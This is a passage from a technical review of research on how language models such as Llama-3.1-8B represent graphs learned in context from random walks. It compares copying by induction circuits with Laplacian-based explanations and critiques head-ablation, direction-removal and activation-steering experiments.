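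A more basic problem with the percolation explanation is that each step of a random walk starts where the previous one ended. The links in the prompt therefore always form a single connected cluster, and separate clusters never form and merge. Percolation would apply only if the model registered some transitions and missed others, so this explanation depends on imperfect recall, just as the copying explanation does.

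The ring prompts produce separate clusters because Park and colleagues build them from random pairs. But a ring breaks into pieces when two of its links are missing, so a large cluster forms only when almost every link has appeared. After 1,000 random pairs from a 1,000-word ring, about 37% of the links are still missing, and the rest form about 230 separate chains.

Park and colleagues nonetheless report an abrupt rise in accuracy on rings of every size up to 1,000, in plots that cover fewer than 1,000 examples. A large cluster of links cannot have caused this rise. The copying rule could explain it, because the rule only requires that the context include an earlier step from the current word.

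On square grids, the two accounts are harder to tell apart by scaling. The number of edges is nearly proportional to the number of words, so the context needed to fill half the edges is roughly proportional to it too. A measured exponent near 1 would therefore fit both accounts.

### The 9×9 cylinder

Wurgaft and colleagues extended the task to a 9×9 cylinder, a larger grid of 81 words with two opposite edges joined. With 2,048 words of context, Llama-3.1-8B reached more than 80% accuracy. Spreading probability evenly over the 81 words would score 4.7%. They used the cylinder mainly for experiments in steering the model by changing its activations, which a later section describes.

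The result shows that accurate prediction is not limited to small flat grids. Whether it requires more than copying depends on how often the prompt repeats each transition, which one can work out from the shapes alone. Copying treats "apple bird" and "bird apple" as separate facts, so each edge counts twice. A 4×4 grid has 48 such directed edges and a 5×5 grid has 80. The 9×9 cylinder has 81 edges within its nine rings and 72 between them, for a total of 153 edges, or 306 directed edges.

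A walk of 2,048 words has 2,047 steps. In the long run, a random walk uses every directed edge equally often, whether or not it can step straight back. A walk of this length therefore crosses each directed edge of the cylinder about 6.7 times on average.

That is enough for copying to do well. The copying rule fails only when the walk reaches a word for the first time, which happens at most 81 times in 2,048 positions. With perfect recall, the rule would average about 96% over the whole prompt and close to 100% by the end. Copying could therefore produce an accuracy a little above 80%, so the cylinder result doesn't show that the model has inferred the graph as a whole.

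### Separating size from joined edges

Wurgaft and colleagues also used a 5×5 grid with walks of the same length. The 9×9 cylinder is larger than that grid and has joined edges, so either change could cause a difference between the two results. The following figures, calculated from the shapes, show how each change affects a 2,048-word walk.

| Shape | Words | Directed edges | Crossings of each directed edge | Visits to the least and most visited words |
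|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 grid | 16 | 48 | 42.6 | 85 and 171 |
| 5×5 grid | 25 | 80 | 25.6 | 51 and 102 |
| 5×5 cylinder | 25 | 90 | 22.7 | 68 and 91 |
| 9×9 grid | 81 | 288 | 7.1 | 14 and 28 |
| 9×9 cylinder | 81 | 306 | 6.7 | 20 and 27 |
| 9×9 torus | 81 | 324 | 6.3 | 25 and 25 |

Graph size accounts for nearly all of the drop in repetition. Going from a 5×5 to a 9×9 grid reduces the average number of crossings per directed edge from 25.6 to 7.1, while joining two opposite sides of the 9×9 grid to form a cylinder reduces it only to 6.7. If a model relies on copying, its accuracy should be almost the same on the 9×9 grid and the 9×9 cylinder.

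A clean comparison would test a 5×5 grid, a 5×5 cylinder, a 9×9 grid and a 9×9 cylinder, using the same model, pool of words and backtracking rule. A clear difference between the 9×9 grid and the 9×9 cylinder would then suggest that joining the edges has an effect that the number of repetitions cannot explain.

Comparing graphs at equal repetition instead of equal length would also help. A 4×4 grid reaches 6.7 crossings per directed edge after about 320 words, and a 5×5 grid after about 535. If only repetition mattered, accuracy at those lengths should be similar to accuracy on the cylinder after 2,048 words. A lower score on the cylinder could mean that a model is worse at copying from far back in a long prompt, or at distinguishing among more words.

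### How joined edges even out the visits

In the long run, a random walk visits each word in proportion to its number of neighbours. On a flat grid, a corner word has two neighbours, a word along the side has three and a word in the middle has four. The walk therefore visits a middle word twice as often as a corner word.

Joining two opposite sides of the grid to form a cylinder removes the corners. Words on the two open rims have three neighbours and all others have four, so the walk visits the others only a third more often than the rim words. It visits all words in the same ring equally often. On a torus, every word has four neighbours, so the walk visits them all equally often.

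Uneven visits could affect both accuracy and the arrangement of activations. Corner words are visited less often, so the copying rule has fewer examples for them and their average activations are computed from less data. Park and colleagues attribute the stretched middle of their grid plots to the grid's unjoined edges. Wurgaft and colleagues think the 5×5 grid looks like a dome in the activations because its inner words are visited more often.

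Testing this explanation on a torus would not settle the matter. The spectral embedding of a flat grid has a wide middle even if visit frequency plays no part, as the section on the PCA plots explained. On a torus every word has the same surroundings, so both causes of the stretching disappear together. A cylinder has the same problem along its length. It also needs a third coordinate to keep its rings the same size, so a two-dimensional plot may distort it for an unrelated reason.

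A better test, suggested in that section, is a walk that visits all sixteen words equally often. On the flat 4×4 grid, this takes only a small change. From a word on the side, the walk would step to the adjacent corner half the time and to each of the other two neighbours a quarter of the time. Everywhere else, it would choose evenly as before. The graph would keep the same 24 edges, but the walk would use those next to the corners more than the rest. If the middle of the plot stayed as wide as before, visit frequency would be an unlikely cause of that width.

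## Mathematical explanations of why the graph appears

Uneven visits might stretch or squeeze the plotted grid, but they don't explain why it appears. Researchers have proposed four explanations. The model might minimise an energy, its attention heads might mix each word with its neighbours, this mixing might build up over many layers, or the model might learn which words tend to appear later in a walk. A matrix called the graph Laplacian orders patterns by how much they change between neighbouring words. All four processes strengthen the patterns that change least, and PCA then picks out the strongest.

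### Smooth and rough patterns

Let D be the diagonal matrix that holds each word's number of neighbours. The Laplacian is L = D − A, where A is the adjacency matrix. Suppose each word i has a single number xᵢ, such as its horizontal position in a drawing. Then

xᵀLx = Σ (xᵢ − xⱼ)², summed over the edges i–j.

The squared terms come from D, and the cross terms −2xᵢxⱼ come from A. The Dirichlet energy counts each edge twice, so E(x) = 2xᵀLx. Park and colleagues leave out the 2 in their proof, but this doesn't change which x has the lowest energy. For activations with thousands of coordinates, the total energy is the sum of each coordinate's energy.

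An eigenvector of L is a pattern x that L only rescales, so Lx = λx. If x has length 1, then xᵀLx = λ, and the eigenvalue λ measures how much the pattern varies between neighbours. In the four-word ring used earlier to explain the energy, the constant pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) has λ = 0. The patterns (−1, 1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1, 1) have λ = 2, and the alternating pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) has λ = 4. The ring's spectral embedding uses the two patterns with λ = 2 as coordinates, which puts a, b, c and d on the corners of a square in the right order.

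### Energy minimisation

Park and colleagues suggest that the model runs an internal process that lowers the energy as the context grows. Their theorem adds a condition that prevents all words from having the same representation.

Let H be the table of mean token representations, with one row per word. The singular value decomposition splits H into patterns u₁, u₂, … over the words, at right angles to each other, with strengths σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …. The energy splits in the same way:

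E(H) = Σ σₖ² E(uₖ)

The condition requires the first few strengths to be at least ε₁ > ε₂ > … > 0. The energy is lowest when each strength is as small as the condition allows and the strongest pattern is the one with the least energy. The strongest pattern is therefore the constant one, followed by the non-constant eigenvectors in order of smoothness. PCA removes the constant pattern by subtracting the average over the words, so the first two principal components are exactly the spectral embedding.

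The cosine similarities given earlier show a close match on the grid and ring, but are only about 0.75 on the hexagonal lattice. They were computed at the last layer for the grid and lattice and at layer 10 for the ring. When two eigenvalues are equal or nearly so, PCA may return a rotated version of the right pair of eigenvectors. A 45-degree rotation would lower both cosines to 0.71, although the points would still form the same drawing. The lattice's 0.75 could come from such a rotation or from a worse fit, and comparing the planes spanned by each pair would show which.

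The theorem also relies heavily on its condition. The minimum strengths stop the collapse and determine how many directions the activations spread over, but Park and colleagues identify no part of the model that enforces them. Minimising the energy produces a spectral embedding, but a process that minimises nothing can also produce one, so the converse of the theorem does not hold.

### Mixing each word with its neighbours

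The toy model in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* is such a process. It starts from a random vector eᵢ for each word on the 4×4 grid and applies one mixing step:

ẽᵢ = eᵢ + average of eⱼ over the neighbours j of i

Averaging over a word's neighbours imitates attention heads that copy information from the preceding word. A plain average is appropriate because each neighbour precedes the word equally often over a long walk.

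The grid appears because averaging preserves smooth patterns and cancels rough ones. Let P = D⁻¹A be the matrix that replaces each word's value with the average of its neighbours' values. If P multiplies a pattern by μ, one mixing step multiplies it by 1 + μ. On the 4×4 grid, the constant pattern has μ = 1, so mixing doubles it, but PCA removes it. The left-to-right and top-to-bottom gradients come next, with μ = 0.78 and a factor of 1.78. The next pattern, which gives opposite corners the same sign, has a factor of 1.5. A chessboard pattern has μ = −1, so mixing removes it (own calculation).

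Random vectors start with nearly equal strength in all 15 non-constant patterns, so two directions initially hold about 13% of the variance. After one mixing step, the first two components hold about 37%, enough to show a clear grid even though the plot omits most of the variance. In that plot, the middle gap between columns is about twice as wide as the outer gaps, compared with 1.4 times in the spectral embedding (own calculation). The toy model has no walk and no uneven visits, so mixing alone can produce the stretched middle that Park and colleagues attribute to visit frequency.

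Neighbour mixing and energy minimisation are also closer than they seem. On a ring or torus, where every word has the same number d of neighbours, L = d(I − P), and so

I + P = 2(I − L/2d)

Subtracting a multiple of Lx from x is one step of gradient descent on the energy. One round of mixing is therefore a gradient descent step followed by a doubling of all the values. For random vectors on a ten-word ring, one round of mixing lowers the normalised energy from 0.222 to 0.091 (own calculation). A fall in energy is therefore not evidence for an optimisation process rather than simple mixing.

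The toy model assumes that attention heads add neighbours' vectors unchanged, and this assumption matters. Real heads transform a vector before adding it, and Arditi points out that a single head cannot copy the vector unchanged. Suppose instead that the heads moved the neighbours' information into directions unrelated to the original word vectors. The strength of a pattern would then depend on μ², and the chessboard pattern, with μ = −1, would be the strongest non-constant one. PCA would first separate the words into two chessboard colours instead of revealing the grid.

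At least some of the mixing seems to preserve the direction of the preceding word's vector. Individual activations tend to lie between the averages for the current and preceding words, as expected if the model adds something resembling that vector.

jackransome provides further evidence by comparing the planes that PCA finds in different runs. With the same words in the same places, the planes are very similar across ten runs. With the same words in new places they barely align, and with new words as well they are almost unrelated. He had expected the choice of words alone to fix the plane, and he attributes the effect of their placement to neighbour mixing. The arithmetic supports him, because each axis in the toy model is a weighted sum of the word vectors, with weights that depend on where the words are on the grid. The energy does not change when the whole set of activations rotates,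 so energy minimisation alone says nothing about which plane the grid should occupy.

### Averaging over many layers

Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025), in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, extend the averaging to a deep network. Yang and Tanaka also worked on Park and colleagues' paper, but they and Hu reject energy minimisation as the underlying cause. They argue that the earlier account doesn't explain why a model would lower the energy, and that the energy levels off above zero although zero is easy to reach.

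The proof uses a simplified transformer and takes its attention patterns as given. Each position divides its attention among earlier occurrences of the same word (with weight ρ_A), that word's neighbours (ρ_B), all words, and the first token of the prompt.

Two kinds of convergence follow. As the context grows, all occurrences of word x at a given layer approach a single vector zₓ, and at position k the distance from it is at most a constant divided by √k. This requires attention to spread over earlier words roughly in proportion to how often they appear, without concentrating on the start of the prompt. The attention step then acts on the limit vectors:

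zₓ becomes ρ_A zₓ + ρ_B (average of the neighbours' z, weighted by visits) + terms shared by all words.

The shared terms shift all words equally, so PCA removes them. The other two terms multiply each pattern by ρ_A + ρ_B μ, where μ now comes from the visit-weighted average. Over many layers, this factor makes rough patterns negligible relative to smooth ones. The proof also requires that the feed-forward parts, which transform each position separately, don't stretch the rough patterns enough to cancel the effect.

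On a grid, the update has to include the word's own vector as well as the average of its neighbours. With neighbour averaging alone, the chessboard pattern would flip sign at each layer but never shrink. Real transformers meet this requirement because the residual stream carries each word's own vector forward.

Yang and colleagues test their explanation on Llama-3.1-8B. The principal components at positions 2,360 to 2,560 of a grid walk closely match the eigenvectors they predicted. Across layers, the total normalised energy falls while the energy in the smoothest components rises. This fits a process that removes rough patterns and keeps smooth ones. Keeping the smooth ones explains why the total never reaches zero.

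They also find that more than 72% of the attention goes to the same word, its neighbours or the first token. But on a 4×4 grid, attention spread evenly over the context would already put about 28% of its weight on the same word and its neighbours (own calculation). The 72% also includes attention to the first token, which mixes in no neighbours, so it doesn't show how much neighbour averaging takes place.

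The activations also conflict with the theory's claim that all occurrences of a word approach a single vector. If they did, the activations for "math" would form one tight cluster late in the prompt, but Arditi found a separate cluster for each preceding word even there. A head that attends only to the preceding word puts all its weight on one neighbour, so it doesn't spread attention as the theorem requires. Averaging over many occurrences restores the balance between neighbours, so the theory may describe the mean token representations better than the individual activations.

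Yang and colleagues argue that the edges of the plotted grid are squeezed because the visit weights change the graph that the model effectively works with, which distorts its eigenvectors. But by their own formula, the eigenvectors they plot match the predicted activations only after each word's value is divided by the square root of its total edge weight. On a 4×4 grid, this division lowers the ratio of the middle gap to the outer gaps from 2.8 to between 1.3 and 1.4, which is no higher than in the ordinary spectral embedding (own calculation). The visit weights therefore add no squeezing in the limit of many layers. Judging by the toy model, incomplete mixing after only one or a few rounds may be a better explanation.

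Another claim is that depth and context erase the words' original meanings, because those meanings vary irregularly over the graph and so count as rough patterns. The scrambled week tests this claim. In the example ring (Monday, Wednesday, Friday and so on), one mixing step multiplies the new ring by 1.62 and the calendar circle by 0.78 (own calculation). The new ring therefore grows by a factor of 2.1 relative to the calendar circle at each step, and should dominate after a few steps unless the calendar circle starts out far larger. Yet the calendar circle still has the larger spread after layer 21. Either the real mixing is much weaker than in the toy model, or other parts of the network keep restoring the calendar order. Both possibilities limit how far averaging can erase what the model learned in training.

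Yang and colleagues also tested whether the model ignores noise by letting the walk jump to a random word in 1% of its steps and counting illegal transitions over the last 500 words. The input's error rate stayed the same, but with enough context the model's output contained almost no illegal transitions. This result fits copying as well as it fits the theory. With 16 words, a jump leads from a given word to a particular wrong successor about once in 1,600 visits, so a rule that predicts the most frequent successor would never choose it.

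### Does averaging explain the late onset?

Arditi's account explains why the picture improves with context, since the activations approach their limits as the prompt grows. Arditi leaves open why the grid becomes clear so late in the prompt, and mentions the work of Yang and colleagues as a possibly more complete account.

However, the improvement it describes is gradual. Ignoring a slowly growing logarithmic factor, a bound proportional to 1/√k shrinks by a factor of 2.6 between 200 and 1,400 words, with no threshold. Yang and colleagues do not calculate the bound's constant, which depends on the graph and the layer, so we cannot work out when a grid should become visible. The constant can also grow from layer to layer, so late layers might need more words to converge. But it appears only in an upper bound, and the actual errors could be much smaller.

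The theory may fail to explain the late onset because it assumes that the right attention pattern is present throughout. To attend to a word's neighbours, a head must first find earlier places in the context where those neighbours occurred, and it may become better at this as the prompt provides more examples. If the attention pattern takes hundreds of words to develop, that delay causes the late onset. Measuring how much attention goes to neighbours at 50, 200 and 1,400 words would test this.

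### Learning which words come up later

A fourth explanation comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from rewards. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025) propose that a model learns a graph by predicting where the walk will go over many future steps. These predictions form a table called the successor representation. Its entry M(s, s′) is the expected number of visits to word s′ when the walk is now at s. A visit t steps ahead counts as γᵗ, where the discount γ is between 0 and 1 and the current word is step 0.

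Temporal difference learning builds this table one step at a time. After a step from s to s′, it computes the error

δ = 1ₛ + γM(s′, ·) − M(s, ·)

and adds a small multiple of δ to row s. Here 1ₛ is a row with a 1 for word s and 0 elsewhere. The error is the difference between what row s predicted and what the step now suggests. Demircan and colleagues use γ = 0.99 and a learning rate of 0.05. If the table starts at zero and the walk goes from "apple" to "bird", the "apple" row gains 0.05 in its own column. Once the "bird" row has entries, later steps from "apple" to "bird" pass on a small part of them. Information about distant words spreads backwards through the table in this way.

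The experiment gave Llama 3 70B a sequence of 401 words from a random walk on a graph of 15 words. The words form three densely linked groups of five, and each word has four neighbours. Two bottleneck words in each group link it to the other groups. After roughly 100 transitions, the model's accuracy reached about 25%, which is the ceiling because even a perfect predictor can't determine which of the four neighbours comes next. The researchers recorded activations at the comma after each word, where the token is always the same.

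They then trained sparse autoencoders, which represent each activation with a small number of active features, and looked for features that match the successor representation. The best matches had an average correlation of 0.62 with it, compared with 0.49 for a table of transition probabilities. For the learning signals, the correlation was 0.60 with the temporal difference error and 0.18 with a measure of surprise based on the transition table.

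The first comparison doesn't favour temporal difference learning over mixing. In the long run,

M = I + γP + γ²P² + … = (I − γP)⁻¹

so the successor representation multiplies a pattern by 1/(1 − γμ), while the transition table multiplies it by μ. Both have the same eigenvectors, but the successor representation gives much more weight to the smooth ones. Several rounds of neighbour mixing would do so too. A more informative comparison would include the result of two, three or more mixing rounds alongside the transition table.

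The gap between the two error signals is larger and more specific. But the temporal difference error is built from rows of the successor representation, so a feature that follows those rows could correlate with the error without computing it. Demircan and colleagues also set the best-matching feature, in block 64 of 80, to zero. Accuracy fell from 24.3% to 18.9%, and the three groups became distorted in the next block. The feature therefore matters for prediction, but this doesn't show that it carries a learning signal. The main text describes control experiments with unrelated features for the paper's two reward tasks but not for this one.

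Another of their results is harder to explain by simple mixing. From about block 20 onwards, a linear classifier could identify the bottleneck words, even in runs that used different words from its training runs. In the toy model, everything that marks a word's position depends on the vectors of the words around it, so a classifier trained on one set of words should fail on another. Llama must therefore represent bottlenecks partly in a way that doesn't depend on which words are used. This representation could encode the graph's overall structure, or a simpler signal such as how recently the surrounding words appeared, which changes when a walk enters a new group.

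### The same order in all four accounts

The accounts agree exactly for a ring, because every word has two neighbours and a walk visits all words equally often. The ring's patterns are waves that rise and fall a whole number of times around it. We calculated the following figures for a ring of ten words.

| Waves around the ring | Laplacian eigenvalue | Factor from one mixing step | Factor in the successor representation (γ = 0.99) |
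|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 1.81 | 5.02 |
| 2 | 1.38 | 1.31 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 2.62 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 3.62 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

Energy minimisation favours the smallest eigenvalue, and the other accounts favour the largest factor. In Yang and colleagues' account, the factor per layer is ρ_A + ρ_B μ, which gives the same order as long as the word's own vector has enough weight. The single wave comes first in every account. It has two versions, a quarter of a turn apart, and plotting one against the other produces the ring. On grids, the accounts use slightly different averages, so they predict slightly different grids, but the differences are unlikely to be visible in a PCA plot of noisy activations.

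Mixing also works for prompts made of random pairs of neighbours, as in Park and colleagues' ring experiments. Half of the words follow a neighbour and half follow an unrelated word. On average, the unrelated words add the same vector to every word, and PCA removes that vector. The factor for the single wave drops from 1.81 to 1.40, but the order of the patterns stays the same.

### Which shapes fit in a plane

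The eigenvalues also show when a two-dimensional plot can display the graph. A line of m words has eigenvalues 2 − 2cos(πk/m), and a ring of m words has eigenvalues 2 − 2cos(2πk/m), where k is a whole number from 0 to m − 1. For grids, cylinders and tori, each eigenvalue is the sum of one eigenvalue from each direction. I calculated the following values from the shapes.

| Shape | Lowest non-zero eigenvalues | Dimensions that hold the lowest patterns without splitting a tie |
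|---|---|---|
| Three linked groups of five | 0.431 (twice), 3.36 (twice) | 2 |
| Ring of 10 | 0.382 (twice), 1.382 (twice) | 2 |
| 4×4 grid | 0.586 (twice), 1.172 | 2 |
| 9×9 cylinder | 0.121, 0.468 (three times), 0.589 (twice) | 4 to include the circle |
| 4×4 torus | 2 (four times), 4 (six times) | 4 |

The first three shapes have two equally smooth patterns followed by a gap, so a plane is enough to show them. The gap is widest for the three linked groups. One round of mixing would already separate these groups clearly, multiplying the two smoothest patterns by 1.89 and the next by 1.16. Any of the four accounts would therefore predict the three clusters that Demircan and colleagues found in their two-dimensional plots.

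On the 9×9 cylinder that Wurgaft and colleagues used, the smoothest pattern runs from one rim to the other. Three patterns tie for second place. Two of them form the circle around the cylinder, and the third runs lengthwise again, with both rims high and the middle low. The same tie occurs on every cylinder whose length in words equals its circumference.

The second principal component could be any combination of the three tied patterns. If it is the lengthwise pattern, all nine words in each ring land on the same spot, and the nine spots form a parabola. If it is one of the two circle patterns, the plot shows the cylinder from the side, with its front and back on top of each other. Neighbour averaging slightly favours the circle patterns, with μ of 0.877 against 0.870, but small random differences between activations could easily reverse that. Three dimensions are enough to show the cylinder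 if they include both circle patterns, while four include all the tied patterns. The same issue may explain why one of jackransome's plots of other graphs looks like a three-dimensional object projected onto a plane.

On the 4×4 torus, four patterns tie for the largest share of the variance, two for each circular direction. After one round of mixing, these four together account for about 56% of the variance, and a plane can capture only about half of that. PCA returns an arbitrary plane within these four dimensions, so its plot may show no torus even if the activations contain a perfect one. Matsutani and colleagues' four-coordinate probe avoids this problem.

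## Switching off attention heads and moving the activations

Several processes would arrange the activations like the graph, so the arrangement alone can't show how the model makes its predictions. To find out, researchers have interfered with Llama-3.1-8B while it reads a walk. Some switched off attention heads and checked whether the model still predicted accurately and whether its activations still formed a grid. Others changed the activations and checked whether the predicted words changed to match.

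### The induction circuit on a five-word walk

Two kinds of attention head carry out the copying rule together, in what researchers call an induction circuit. If a walk on the 4×4 grid from the first section begins "apple bird car house apple", the circuit predicts "bird" in four steps.

1. At "bird", a previous-token head attends to the position just before it and adds information about "apple" to the activation. The activation at "bird" now carries a mark that amounts to "preceded by apple".
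2. The same head marks "car" as preceded by "bird", "house" as preceded by "car", and the second "apple" as preceded by "house".
3. At the second "apple", an induction head in a later layer compares the current word with the marks at earlier positions. Only "bird" has a matching mark, so the head attends to "bird".
4. The induction head copies the identity of that word into the activation at the second "apple", which raises the probability of "bird" as the next word.

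If the walk goes to "house" instead and later returns to "apple", two positions are marked as "preceded by apple". The induction head can divide its attention between them, and both legal words become more probable.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defined induction heads as heads that complete a sequence such as A B … A with B. Here the name means only the head in steps 3 and 4, though some researchers use it for the whole circuit.

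Steps 1 and 2 are also the neighbour mixing described in the previous section, which can give the words' average representations their grid shape. But the induction head uses the marks at individual positions rather than these averages, so it would work just as well if the averages didn't form a grid.

### Accuracy and the grid without these heads

Before switching the heads off, *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* identified them using text that contains no graph. Each test sequence consists of 32 random tokens followed by the same 32 in the same order. In the second half, an induction head should attend to the token that followed the current token's first appearance, which is 31 positions back. A previous-token head should attend one position back throughout. Arditi scored all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B on both patterns by averaging these attention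 weights over 32 sequences, then ranked the heads on each score.

Arditi then set the output of the top-ranked heads to zero while the model read 16 walks, one from each starting word on the 4×4 grid. The control was to switch off 32 random heads from outside both top-32 lists, averaging the results over four such sets.

| Heads switched off | Rule-following accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 |
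| 32 random heads | about 0.85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 |

Switching off four induction heads, 0.4% of the model's heads, lowers performance by about 30 percentage points, compared with about five for 32 random heads.

Switching off the top induction heads lowers accuracy, but accuracy still rises as the prompt gets longer. When the top previous-token heads are switched off instead, accuracy levels off as the prompt grows. The circuit could explain this difference, because induction heads match on the information that previous-token heads write about preceding tokens. Without that information, a longer prompt gives the induction heads nothing more to match. When only the strongest induction heads are off, weaker ones can still use the information.

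The PCA plots show a sharper difference. The sixteen averages still form a grid with the top 32 induction heads off, but not with the top 32 previous-token heads off. Arditi concludes that the model solves the task by copying, and that the grid is a by-product of the mixing that previous-token heads do.

### How far the head ablations support the by-product view

Switching off the induction heads gives the more informative result. Accuracy falls to 0.40 while the grid stays in place, so a grid in the activations is not enough for accurate prediction. This weakens Park and colleagues' inference from timing that the reorganised activations allow the model to perform well. At the least, something else has to turn the grid into predictions.

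Switching off the previous-token heads is weaker evidence, because nearly every explanation predicts that the model will then fail. Even a model that builds a complete map has to learn from the walk which words are adjacent, and to do that it needs these heads to move information from each position to the next.

If the grid is a by-product, removing it should also leave accuracy unchanged. Head ablation can't test this, because the heads that produce the grid also produce the marks that copying needs. Arditi's experiments show high accuracy with a grid, low accuracy with a grid, and low accuracy without one. They don't show high accuracy without a grid, which would be direct evidence that the model doesn't need it.

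The ablations also don't establish that copying explains all of the accuracy. In the conference abstract of *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, Arditi writes that induction circuits can "fully" explain performance and, more cautiously, that the geometry "may be a byproduct". The experiments seem to support the claim about geometry better than the claim about performance. Accuracy without the top 32 heads of either kind is still 0.30 to 0.40, compared with 0.188 for an even spread over the words. Lower-ranked copying heads or another mechanism may account for the remaining accuracy. One could test this by keeping only the copying heads active on the walk, replacing the other heads' outputs with their averages, and checking whether accuracy stays near 0.90.

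Setting a head's output to zero can give later layers input unlike anything in training, because the head's average output may be far from zero. The random heads control for this only in part, since they may have smaller outputs or sit in less critical layers. The comparison of grids also relies on plots of the first two principal components. A weaker grid could still be present in later components, as the new ring was in the scrambled week, and normalised energy would help to detect it.

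Arditi limits the conclusion to walks on the 4×4 grid, where copying is enough. In other settings, a changed representation may have a larger effect. Arditi cites 2025 work by Yona and colleagues in which examples in a prompt overrode a word's usual meaning, and this affected the model's behaviour. Tasks with hierarchical or context-dependent structure would be a harder test, because an induction circuit can't solve them by itself.

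### Removing the directions that hold the grid

In a one-person replication on his personal blog, jackransome came closer to the missing case by removing the directions in which the grid lies, without switching off any heads. PCA gave a slightly different plane for each of his ten walks with the same words in the same places, so he ran PCA again on the twenty directions that span these planes. He kept the top three, which explain 93.3% of the variation among the twenty, and removed them from the activations while the model read ten new prompts of 1,500 words.

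He also combined this with switching off what he calls copy heads.

| Removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.4% |
| Three random directions | 89.7% |
| Three grid directions | 69.5% |
| Top 32 copy heads | 28% |
| Top 32 copy heads and three grid directions | 20% |

The copy heads are probably the previous-token heads. His 28% and the 55% he quotes for switching off the top two are both close to Arditi's figures for previous-token heads. He also writes that switching off induction heads destroys the grid in Arditi's experiments, but only switching off previous-token heads does.

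jackransome concludes that the geometry is a significant part of how the copy heads contribute to performance, though not all of it. When he removed both the top two heads and the grid directions, the two losses roughly added up. He takes this to mean that other parts of the model also help to build the representation, and that the two heads help in other ways too. The result for 32 heads is harder to read. From 28%, accuracy can fall only nine points before it reaches the 18.8% of an even spread, so the drop to 20% can't be compared with the 20-point drop in the intact model.

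Removing three random directions is a weak control because three out of 4,096 contain on average less than 0.1% of the variance of the activations, so removing them changes almost nothing. The three grid directions are among those in which the words differ most. In the toy model of mixing, the first three components hold about half of the variance between words (own calculation). Removing the grid directions therefore makes "apple" harder to tell from "opera", which would harm the copying rule even if the model made no use of the grid.

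A fairer control would remove three directions that separate the words just as strongly but don't follow the grid. Repeating the test with other words and placements would also help, since all ten prompts used the same grid. Still, the model keeps most of its accuracy without these directions. Either it doesn't depend heavily on the grid, or enough of the grid remains in other directions, as jackransome suggests. A later section describes an experiment in which Matsutani and colleagues also erased a subspace.

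### Moving the current word to another node

Giving the model a misleading position is a more specific test than removing information. If the model uses a word's place in the grid, moving the activation for "apple" to where "opera" lies should make the model predict the neighbours of "opera".

Park and colleagues tried this on the last word of the prompt. They averaged the activations of the target word over its occurrences in the last 200 positions, and gave the last word the same values along the first two or three principal components. Everything else in its activation stayed as it was. If h is the activation of the last word, h̄ the average for the target word, and v₁, v₂, … the principal directions, the changed activation is

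h′ = h + Σ ((h̄ − h) · vₖ) vₖ, summed over the first two or three k.

They generated 1,000 prompts for each graph and moved the last word to every other node in turn. The table gives three scores: how often the model's top prediction is a neighbour of the target word, how often at least one of its top three predictions is, and the total probability the model gives to the target's neighbours.

| Change to the last word | Grid: top word | Grid: top three | Grid: probability | Ring: top word | Ring: top three | Ring: probability |
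|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Random vector | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| Two components | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| Three components | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.76 |

The scores without any change are above zero because different words can share neighbours. On a 4×4 grid, if a model always predicts a neighbour of the original word, its prediction will also be a neighbour of another randomly chosen word about 14% of the time (own calculation).

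Moving the word therefore has a large but incomplete effect. With two components changed, 45% of the probability still goes elsewhere. The score for the top three words makes the effect look more complete than it is, because if the model divides its probability between the old word's neighbours and the new word's, its top three will usually include at least one of the new word's neighbours.

For the honeycomb, the printed scores with two components changed are 0.30, 0.32 and 0.69, which can't all be right. A word in a honeycomb has at most three neighbours, and if none of them is among the top three predictions, together they hold at most half of the probability. A top-three score of 0.32 therefore allows an average probability of at most 0.66, which is below the printed 0.69. The scores with three components changed, 0.42, 0.46 and 0.82, have the same problem. The columns are probably in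 the wrong order, with the probability printed first. If so, the top word is a neighbour of the target in 32% of cases with two components changed and 46% with three, compared with 7% without a change.

Park and colleagues call the method rudimentary and claim only that the components have *some* causal role. They suggest that other directions may hold richer information, for example about neighbouring words.

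The third component raises the top-word score from 0.57 to 0.68 on the grid and from 0.61 to 0.77 on the ring. Two coordinates are enough to place a word on either shape, so a model that read its position from the plane in the plots should gain little from a third. The score may instead rise because each added component makes "apple" more like "opera" in general. Sixteen averages can differ in at most 15 directions, so copying all 15 would replace everything that distinguishes the average "apple" from the average "opera". Any mechanism that predicts the right words after "opera" would then also predict them after the altered "apple", whether or not it uses a map. Repeating the test with four or more components would show whether the score levels off early, as a map would suggest, or keeps rising.

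### Fitting a curved surface to the graph

Wurgaft and colleagues moved the representation of the current word along a path through many intermediate points. They argue that the geometry of representations is "not merely incidental", and that changes that follow it should produce natural predictions along the way. Ekdeep Singh Lubana, a senior author on the paper, was also a lead author on the original graph tracing paper.

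The researchers first fit a surface to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B on the 5×5 grid and the 9×9 cylinder, using the 2,048-word walks described earlier. They take the activation of each prompt's last word at layer 28 of 32 and reduce it to 64 dimensions with PCA. They then average these activations by the word's location on the graph, which gives 25 points for the grid and 81 for the cylinder.

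The researchers also give each point its true coordinates on the graph, such as row 2, column 4. A thin-plate spline then maps any pair of coordinates u, including values between the rows and columns, to a point s(u) in the 64-dimensional space. The resulting surface passes through the original points and bends as little as possible between them. On the cylinder, one coordinate runs in a circle, so the researchers place copies of every point one full turn before and after it to make the surface close on itself.

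To steer from one location to another, they compare two paths, where t goes from 0 to 1 in 50 steps:

- straight line: (1 − t)h₀ + t h₁
- along the surface: s((1 − t)u₀ + t u₁)

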